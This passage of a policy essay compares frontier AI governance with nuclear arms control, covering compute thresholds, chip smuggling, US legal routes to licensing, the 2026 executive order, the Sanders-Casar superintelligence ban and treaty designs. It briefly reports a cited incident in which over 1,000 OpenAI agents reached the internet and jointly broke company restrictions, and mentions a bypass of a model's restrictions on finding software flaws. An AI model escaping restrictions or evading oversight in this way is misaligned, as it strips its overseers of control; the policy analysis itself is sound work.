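To preserve the original five-year delay, regulators would have to cut the limit after five years from 16 H100s to about one-fifteenth of an H100. The rules would then cover ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

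The factor of three is a historical average, and progress can be uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing by itself. A regulator could easily respond too late to another jump of that size. The draft would let the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the governments in charge would have to agree.

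The proposal would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a limit on chips meaningful. This makes the proposal far more intrusive than counting hardware. Nuclear inspectors can keep treating 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity without restricting physics research.

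Faster chips cause a smaller problem. The draft measures computing power in H100s rather than by the number of chips, so a chip ten times as fast as an H100 counts as ten. But the same computing power will fit into less space and probably cost less, so it will be easier to hide. One of Nvidia's newer server racks already exceeds the 16-H100 limit.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but chip smuggling has been far more extensive than nuclear smuggling has ever been. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally. They give no source for this very wide range, but even 100,000 H100s would be enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

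Court cases give firmer evidence, though only of what prosecutors allege. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the illegal sale of 130 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. They called a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would hold 1,040 chips, each faster than an H100.

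In December the US Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese national, in a case that also involves employees of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors say Shao used front companies to hide that orders were for customers in China, some with military ties. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the alleged scheme used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real servers had left. If that is true, inspectors who only count servers are easy to fool, and they will need a way to verify a chip's identity.

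Both cases involve insiders at companies that handle the chips lawfully. Nuclear and biological controls are also vulnerable to insiders. The cases also show how hard it is to enforce a ban on sales to one country. Baker and colleagues suggest instead allowing sales on the condition that buyers accept checks, much as nuclear exporters do. If the United States could verify how buyers used the chips, it could allow more sales abroad and still prevent the military uses it worries about.

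A foreign company can also rent chips over the internet without importing any. MIRI's draft would allow this even for customers in countries outside the agreement, because the chips would stay in monitored data centres, though the draft leaves open the option of a ban. Renting is arguably easier to control than smuggling, since the cloud company can see some of what its customer does and can cut the customer off. But a customer could split a job among several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part, as each of the Khan network's suppliers did.

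### Copies, distillation and open weights

At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sixteen H100s, the largest set of chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold and run a stolen copy of that model. The draft is designed to stop dangerous models from being trained, and Scher and colleagues accept that controlling the use of such models after training would take much more invasive measures.

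Developers can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, they collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model on them. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

Distillation can take very little computing. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or fragment of a word. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 800,000 answers from a stronger model, each 6,000 tokens long. That would take about 2×10²¹ operations, a fifth of the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval, and 16 H100s could do it in about four days. The result would probably be weaker than the model that wrote the answers, but chip inspectors would have no reason to notice the training. The company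 that runs the stronger model is more likely to notice, because it can look for customers who request answers in bulk.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on the market. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

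The true gap may be longer. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be training their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. These comparisons also leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

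Even with a gap of ten months between closed and open models, governments would have less than a year to respond to a dangerous closed model before anyone could download a similar one, unless they also restricted the developers of open models. MIRI's draft would let people keep using models that are already public and would ban only large amounts of further training, so it would have to take effect before anyone published a dangerous model.

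## Whether private AI development could be restricted by law

Counting chips is a way to enforce a restriction on AI, but a legislature would first have to pass one. A common argument for doing so starts from the ban on private nuclear weapons:

1. No company may build a nuclear weapon, however good its intentions.
2. Some AI developers say that their own product may become as dangerous as nuclear weapons.
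3. Governments should treat equally dangerous technologies alike.
4. Governments should therefore license private work on the most capable AI, take it over or forbid it.

The third step leaves open whether a frontier model is more like a warhead or a reactor. Anthropic prefers the reactor comparison, writing in a passage quoted in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026) that the right comparison for the most advanced AI may be "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to today's software rules.

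### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument gained practical importance in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Department of Defense then designated the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Congress had created the power to make such designations in 2018, largely to keep parts made by the Chinese company Huawei out of military equipment. If the designation stood, firms such as Amazon and Nvidia would have to keep Anthropic's products out of their Pentagon work. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

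Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought Anthropic should have expected this. In an essay quoted by the blogger John Gruber (2026), Thompson argued that international law depends on power, and that a few capabilities limit what even the United States can do. For example, it can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. If a private company had developed such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy the company. He thought the same would apply to an AI company whose product was as powerful as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it could be.

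According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson meant this as a description of how governments behave and did not endorse the Pentagon's conduct. But he also pointed out that Americans elected their government and not Amodei, a point about legitimacy that Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* takes up.

The argument was a good prediction, since the Pentagon did try to punish the company, but it does not show that the government had the right to do so. It also supports state control of AI better than a ban, because a government that wants to use a model on its own terms needs someone to build it.

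Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, agreed with part of this. He said that no military should let a contractor keep a "kill switch" on technology the military relies on, and that in the Pentagon's place he would probably have refused to buy from Anthropic. But he objected to the government threatening to destroy a company for declining to sell on the government's terms, and he gave two reasons why the nuclear comparison fails.

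The first reason is that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation, with thousands of uses across the economy. Factories made chemical weapons and bombers possible, but free societies restricted particular weapons and uses rather than giving the state control of all factories. The second reason is that the government had other suppliers. Patel accepts that no private company should be the only one able to build robot armies and superhuman hackers, but he expects many competitors.

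The narrow gap between open and closed models supports Patel's expectation of competition. But competition does not make a dangerous product safer, and it gives a government more developers to watch. Patel would punish destructive uses such as cyberattacks, whoever carries them out. Weapons law also punishes destructive uses, but it forbids possession as well, because punishing someone after a nuclear explosion is too late. His approach therefore works best for harms that a country can survive and learn from.

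Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, found it "insane" that the government might let a start-up develop superintelligence, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. Patel replied that nobody is qualified to look after superintelligence, and that giving the job to the Pentagon or the White House would be no better.

### Who owned the technology in 1946

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government already owned the bomb, the plants that made its material and most of the secret knowledge behind it. Contractors ran the plants, but they had no commercial nuclear business to lose. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, observes that people took state control of the bomb for granted, partly because a government body had built it.

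To take AI development out of private hands, Congress would have to take over a working industry, whereas in 1946 it mostly kept a private nuclear industry from starting. AI companies own their models and know more about them than any regulator does. They own or rent the data centres, and they sell to customers who have built businesses around their products. Much of the underlying science is public.

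The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. In 1946 Congress compensated the owners of fissile material and of cancelled patents, but there were few of them. Buying the leading AI companies would cost far more. A president could not easily seize the companies without Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

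The current proposal closest to public ownership is Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026. It would impose a 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The public would become a large shareholder, but private companies would still build the models.

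### Monopoly, licence or a ban on one product

American nuclear law offers three forms of restriction that Congress could adapt.

| Form | Nuclear precedent | What it would mean for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| State monopoly | The 1946 Act | The government owns the largest data centres and the best models | Private companies already own them |
| Licensing | The 1954 Act | Companies need approval to train a model, publish its weights or sell access | The regulator must be able to judge whether a model is safe |
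| Ban on one product | The ban on private atomic weapons | Nobody may build a defined type of AI, and the rest stays legal | Congress must define something that may not exist yet |

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the United States could constrain dangerous AI, examine licensing in most detail. They draw on three existing regulators:

- **Aircraft.** The Federal Aviation Administration approves a design, then separately approves a factory to make copies of it.
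- **Medicines.** The Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug in stages, from early research to monitoring after sale, so it can find problems before the product is finished.
- **Reactors.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires safety features as well as permission to build and operate. For AI, these could include keeping a model off the internet and preventing anyone from copying it out of the data centre.

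The aircraft comparison is weakest at the second stage, because copying published weights doesn't require a factory. A regulator would therefore need to decide whether to allow a model before it is released, and preferably before it is trained.

A product ban would disrupt the rest of the industry least, if Congress could define the product. Congress defined an atomic weapon by its "principal purpose", but a general-purpose model has no principal purpose. The definition would have to rest on what a model can do. Unlike someone building a bomb, developers may not know whether their model meets that definition until they have trained and tested it.

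The journalist Derek Thompson suggested in an interview that the nuclear comparison holds only for the parts of AI that resemble nuclear weapons. That view fits well with a law that licenses frontier models in general and bans specific capabilities. It is harder to apply to a single model that can both write a spreadsheet and find a way into a bank's computers.

### What free speech law would allow

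The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts sometimes treat software as speech. Mark and Scher think it would protect some parts of an AI system more than others.

| Part | Probably protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training and inference algorithms | Yes | People write them, read them and discuss them |
| Model weights | No | They instruct a machine and do not communicate ideas between people |
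| Text a model writes for a user | Yes | A person is using a tool to speak, and listeners have rights too |
| The model as a speaker in its own right | No | A corporation is a group of people with speech rights, and a model is not |

Mark and Scher's main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a dispute from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, and export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it. A district court held that the program's source code, the version people can read, was speech. The Ninth Circuit appeal court also sided with Bernstein, but did not extend the protection to object code, the version a computer runs. Mark and Scher compare a model's weights to object code because nobody discusses those trillions of numbers one by one.

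*Bernstein* is a weak precedent for deciding whether a law could restrict model weights. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the Supreme Court never considered the question. Later courts have looked at how much a program expresses ideas and how much it only performs a function. Mark and Scher illustrate this distinction with a skyscraper, whose plans express an architect's ideas but must still include fire exits.

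Critics could answer that a language model's function is to produce expression, so the function and the expression can't be separated. If officials blocked a model's release because they disliked what it might write, a court could well treat the order as a restriction on the writing. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing law either way. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

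Even protected speech can be subject to some restrictions. Mark and Scher expect courts to judge two policies very differently.

**Classifying AI research** would follow the born-secret rule for nuclear data. It would stop scientists from publishing their own ideas, so courts would presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. One trial judge accepted that argument against *The Progressive* in 1979, but the magazine's article was about a weapon that already existed. A paper on training models more cheaply might contribute to a disaster years later, through many other people's work, so it would be hard for the government to show that the threat was immediate.

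**Licensing the release of models** would probably survive a constitutional challenge, because it works through an administrative procedure that can include safeguards for developers. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to get a prompt court ruling before imposing a lasting ban. An AI regulator would be in a strong position if it met similar conditions, but not if it could delay a model indefinitely for secret reasons.

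### What Congress would have to authorise

An agency could not create such a system under existing statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law.

In that law, Congress would need to create a regulator and authorise it to make rules faster than usual. An agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments and responds to them before the rule takes effect, which can take longer than a generation of AI models lasts. The law should also say when a developer becomes entitled to approval, because a company with that entitlement can demand a fair process before the government takes it away. Mark and Scher think this due process problem is minor and that slow rulemaking is the largest obstacle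 to licensing.

Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission could adjust the bomb-quantity threshold without a new law. An AI law could save time in the same way by naming the dangerous capabilities and letting the regulator update the tests for them. The regulator would have to rely on tests that a developer might dispute, however, whereas the Commission had a physical quantity to work from.

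### The June 2026 order

The United States has so far moved towards licensing without a licensing law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, that April.

The order invites developers to submit their most capable models for up to 30 days of classified testing before release. According to the Brennan Center, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump worried that this would stifle innovation. The order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

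Ten days later, before the testing could have begun, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It apparently acted because another company had warned of a way to bypass the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Export controls can affect domestic sales because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic withdrew all public access to both models and restored it on 1 July.

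OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Two cases are limited evidence, but in both, companies waited for the government's permission. A developer thinking of ignoring a request would have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

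A nuclear firm under the 1954 Act could at least read the conditions for a licence, ask for a hearing and challenge the decision in court. The administration reportedly completed the AI framework in early August but kept it secret. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, went to court for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

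Critics of the order disagree about what to change. Heath (2026) objects in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that it relies on broad presidential discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) sees the outline of a workable system but regrets that it is not mandatory. A law with compulsory tests, published criteria and a right of appeal would address both objections.

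Such a law would also need a regulator with enough staff. The order makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly responsible for testing. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead.

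### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go further. In September 2026 they introduced a bill that combines a permanent product ban with a temporary pause and a licensing system. Their summary, published as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out the main parts:

- **The ban.** No person or entity may develop or deploy superintelligence. The term covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.
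- **The pause.** Advanced AI development stops until a new federal department has set rules and procedures for reviewing models.
- **The regulator.** The department monitors frontier models, supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversees the destruction of any superintelligence.
- **The penalties.** People face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

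The prison term is lighter than the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though the sponsors describe them as similar. Section 2272 of the US Code sets a minimum of 25 years for violating the atomic weapons ban.

The sponsors of the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence base their case partly on recent accidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also point out that leading developers had promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and accuse them of doing nothing meaningful to keep that promise.

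Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

The most specific objection concerns the bill's wording. Besides superintelligence, the bill would ban any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another involves circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use.

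*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill's sponsors have said today's models can do both. It also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. That may or may not count as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that can "automate" it, with no such qualifier.

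The objection is convincing as a reading of the text. The sponsors want to pause today's frontier work, so some overlap with present systems is deliberate. But pausing the building of new models is very different from making it a crime to possess existing ones. Read literally, the ban could apply to someone who had downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait. The atomic weapons ban did not have this problem, because no member of the public owned an atomic bomb when Congress passed it.

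Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, while the atomic weapons ban applies only to people who act knowingly. A stricter rule may be justified for AI, because a developer could choose not to test a model and so avoid knowing what it can do. This reasoning applies much more strongly to a frontier company than to an ordinary user, and a narrower bill could treat them differently.

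Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Congress would still need to define that term, which the current bill uses once without a definition.

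### How much power the state would gain

People who worry about state power fear that enforcing a ban would require the government to watch everyone's computers. They also fear that officials would use a licensing system to control what AI companies and their customers say.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responds to the objection that an AI ban would give governments too much power. Its page *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* argues that governments could enforce a ban by watching the few places with enough chips and electricity to build cutting-edge AI. It says a ban would not have to be more invasive for ordinary people than nuclear controls are. Governments would also have to give up superintelligence themselves, much as members of the Biological Weapons Convention gave up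 biological weapons.

This answer holds only while training needs so much hardware. The same page acknowledges that a laptop might be enough in ten years and, like MIRI's draft treaty, proposes stopping the research as well. Regulators would then have to monitor not only large data centres but also laboratories, universities and published papers, where free speech law protects people most strongly.

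The second concern worries Patel more. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a president could use them against almost any model. Officials could call a model deceptive for criticising the government's tariffs, or a security threat for refusing to help with mass surveillance. Limiting inspections to large data centres would not prevent this, because the officials would be abusing their power to approve models.

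The Center for American Progress says that, under secret rules, an administration could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and keep it from the Democrats. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to make that power temporary and to require public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

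Those limits would make abuse harder to hide and easier to reverse, but would not remove the temptation. A ban on one defined product would give officials less discretion than licensing would, because they would have no routine approvals to grant or withhold. But if the definition were as broad as the bill's list of precursors, prosecutors would have the discretion instead.

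## Proposals for an international AI agreement

A law in one country would not stop a developer in another, so many people who want to restrict frontier AI also want governments to agree on limits. They often start from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history.

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI, looked closely at some part of nuclear history or strategy, and made recommendations. The 43 works address four problems: how to govern a transformative technology in its early years, how to manage rivalry between states, what international institutions could do, and how to regulate safety within countries.

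Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can help even where the two differ. The comparison provides existing terms for discussing deterrence and stability, as well as warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the wartime bomb project. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind. The history also makes people willing to discuss a wider range of policies. Governments seriously debated the Baruch Plan, so it is not absurd to propose an international monopoly on the most dangerous AI work.

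This is a good defence of the comparison as a way of thinking, but it does not show whether any particular treaty would work. Hatz also looked only at works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so the sample includes few people who think it has none.

### Five designs

| Design | Main precedent | What states would have to do | Why they might comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency for AI | The IAEA | Accept common standards and inspections | Technical help, and fear of exposure |
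| NPT+ | The NPT | Limit the spread of advanced AI and follow rules on its use | A share of the benefits |
| Chips for Peace | Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace | Regulate frontier AI at home and keep chips from outsiders | Access to chips and benefits |
| A ban on superintelligence | The Biological Weapons Convention | Give up superintelligence and stop companies from building it | Fear of losing control of it |
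| Threatened sabotage | Nuclear deterrence | Hold back from a bid for dominance | Fear that a rival would wreck their data centres |

The IAEA is the most popular model for an international AI agency. OpenAI's leaders proposed something like it in 2023, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited it as an example. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares it with four other security arrangements and points out that the IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. An AI agency built this way would depend on the Security Council to enforce its rules, and the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have a veto there.

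The IAEA's Board offers a useful formula for sharing power. Countries with advanced nuclear technology get 13 of its 35 seats, and a conference of all the members elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. A similar AI board would guarantee seats to the leading AI powers and fill most seats by election.

Updating the rules quickly would be harder to arrange. Wasil and colleagues also studied the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology. Its members decide by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. Blocked updates would do more harm to an AI agreement, because better algorithms would soon make a fixed limit on computing power obsolete.

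The United States and China could instead set up their own body. Under the START treaties, a commission of American and Russian officials settled disputes confidentially and also by consensus. It handled several disagreements under the first treaty, but by early 2023 Russia had not attended a session since October 2021.

### Restraint in return for benefits

Two of the designs offer states something in return for accepting limits. One is NPT+, which Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024. Only a limited number of states would have advanced AI, and they would follow common rules on its use and share its benefits with the others. Hatz suggests that such an agreement might need less intrusive monitoring than other designs. But it would recreate the division between haves and have-nots that India objected to in the NPT, a risk Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

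Cullen O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, from the same year, proposes that members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and jointly denying chips and other essential inputs to non-member states. The last commitment corrects a weakness of Atoms for Peace, which spread nuclear skills before there were strong rules on their use.

Withholding chips puts pressure on a country only if it wants to buy them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese firms had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own supply, though he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Chips for Peace might therefore work better on countries without a chip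 industry than on China, whose participation matters most.

States would also have to trust that the benefits would continue. In 2015 Iran accepted nuclear limits and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Iran kept to the limits for a while, then began to abandon them. A government deciding whether to trade its own AI programme for foreign chips would probably study that case closely.

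### A ban, or a threat

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence now, before another "warning shot" (summary of *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti 2026). This resembles the domestic ban that Sanders and Casar propose, but it is addressed to governments in general.

A universal ban is fairer than the NPT because it exempts no country. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same advantage, but Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to detect the Soviet bioweapons programme partly to the treaty's lack of verification. The MIRI draft treaty includes chip monitoring to avoid the same mistake.

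Compliance with a ban on superintelligence would depend heavily on whether leaders believe anyone could control it. If they think nobody could, each has a selfish reason not to build it, and inspectors mainly need to reassure them that the others agree. But if they think it would obey whoever built it first, cheating could bring an enormous reward, and even good inspections might not deter them.

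In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence by sabotage that needs no treaty. The threat that rivals would respond by attacking its critical AI infrastructure would discourage each major power from seeking dominance through superintelligence.

Data centres are vulnerable to attack. Ukrainian drones have damaged three belonging to the Russian company Yandex, according to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026). But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether the United States or China would risk a war with the other by bombing its data centres.

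The timing also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival finishes and so must know how close the rival is. Governments could easily get this wrong, and each would have a reason to hide its progress. Relying on sabotage could also make a later agreement harder to verify. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, for example, inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium they had been measuring.

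### Objections to the nuclear model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, make three objections to using nuclear non-proliferation as a model for governing AI in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

First, AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI has uses throughout the economy and is not itself a weapon. It might help someone develop a weapon, but so might a physics doctorate, and governments do not regulate physics degrees the way they regulate weapons.

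This is a good argument against banning all AI, which few people propose, but a weaker one against narrower rules. Chemistry is also useful throughout the economy, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans its use for weapons while letting the rest of the industry operate under inspection. The comparison with a doctorate also ignores scale. Training a physicist takes years, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

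Their second objection is that nobody can control access to AI. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. In AI, chips come closest to meeting it, but people smuggle them, Chinese firms may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Once someone has trained a model, others can copy it.

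The smuggling cases and the short lag of open models behind the leading ones have mostly supported them on this point. But Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls gain some time, and they say the main question is how to use it. Supporters of a treaty could reply that governments should use it to negotiate one.

The third objection is that AI's strategic value increases gradually, so a treaty has no obvious line to draw. Even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas a slightly better AI model gives a slightly larger advantage. Arms control negotiators have dealt with this problem before. New START's warhead limit had no special significance, but both sides could count warheads against it. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. If it did, the point at which AI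 becomes superintelligent would matter very much, and governments might not recognise that point until someone had passed it.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. This could be stricter for companies than an agency modeled on the IAEA, since the FDA can keep a medicine off the market until its maker proves it safe, and the IAEA has no such power over a reactor. Aviation standards work well because every country wants planes to land safely. Similar standards for AI would help less with a government that wants to keep a military advantage.

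Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear politics, raises a different concern in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). She argues that three parts of the analogy deserve more scrutiny: command and control, safety, and the habit of describing AI development as a new Manhattan Project. In 2024, a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for AI, and in 2025 the US Energy Secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

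Gibbons finds the comparison partly apt for command and control. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can similarly make a decision that affects millions of people. But a launch kills people directly and within the hour, while the harm from a released model comes later, through the many people who use it. Gibbons cites two analysts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful, improvable technology to the public.

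Nuclear treaties therefore offer little guidance on releasing AI models, which may be the most important decision. States could still adopt a modest rule based on the debate over nuclear launch authority, requiring someone outside an AI company to approve the release of its most capable models. Some members of Congress want more than one person to approve the first use of nuclear weapons, and some other nuclear-armed countries already involve several people in the decision.

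### Genetic engineering as another precedent

If AI turns out to be dangerous but widely accessible, the nuclear model may not fit, and Vermeer, in the RAND study, suggests using the governance of genetic engineering as a model instead. Internet governance might suit AI that poses little risk, but Vermeer advises caution about copying the way encryption was governed. As encryption software spread, the United States largely gave up the export rules that Daniel Bernstein had challenged, which suggests that published model weights could also be hard to control.

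The Asilomar conference is the best-known episode in the governance of genetic engineering. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned their advice into rules for the laboratories it funded. The bird flu pause of 2012 and the warning about mirror life both followed this example.

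Asilomar shows that scientists can stop research before a disaster and without a treaty. But most of those researchers worked at universities and depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. Frontier AI developers are rival companies with their own investors. In September 2026 the heads of several, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for slower development, according to Mahmood, but no company wants to slow down by itself. One or more governments would have to make them all stop together.

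### The conditions behind the NPT

In a 2025 study summarised by Hatz, RAND's Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Other countries also needed a reason to join. Whether similar conditions exist for AI depends on whether governments agree about the danger, whether the leading powers feel exposed to it, and whether there is a benefit to share.

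Governments only partly agree about the danger of AI. Everyone saw what happened to Hiroshima, and AI has caused nothing comparable. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control at the White House in September 2026, while President Trump resisted curbs. Even worried governments may fear different things. China's spy chief has warned that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule, according to Mahmood. The Party could respond with tighter censorship, which would do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI.

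China is more vulnerable than the United States, at least in the ordinary military sense. Mahmood estimates that China produces about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States and that its laboratories are six to twelve months behind. Some American policymakers want to extend that lead to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping that China would then accept a deal for fear of a worse one later.

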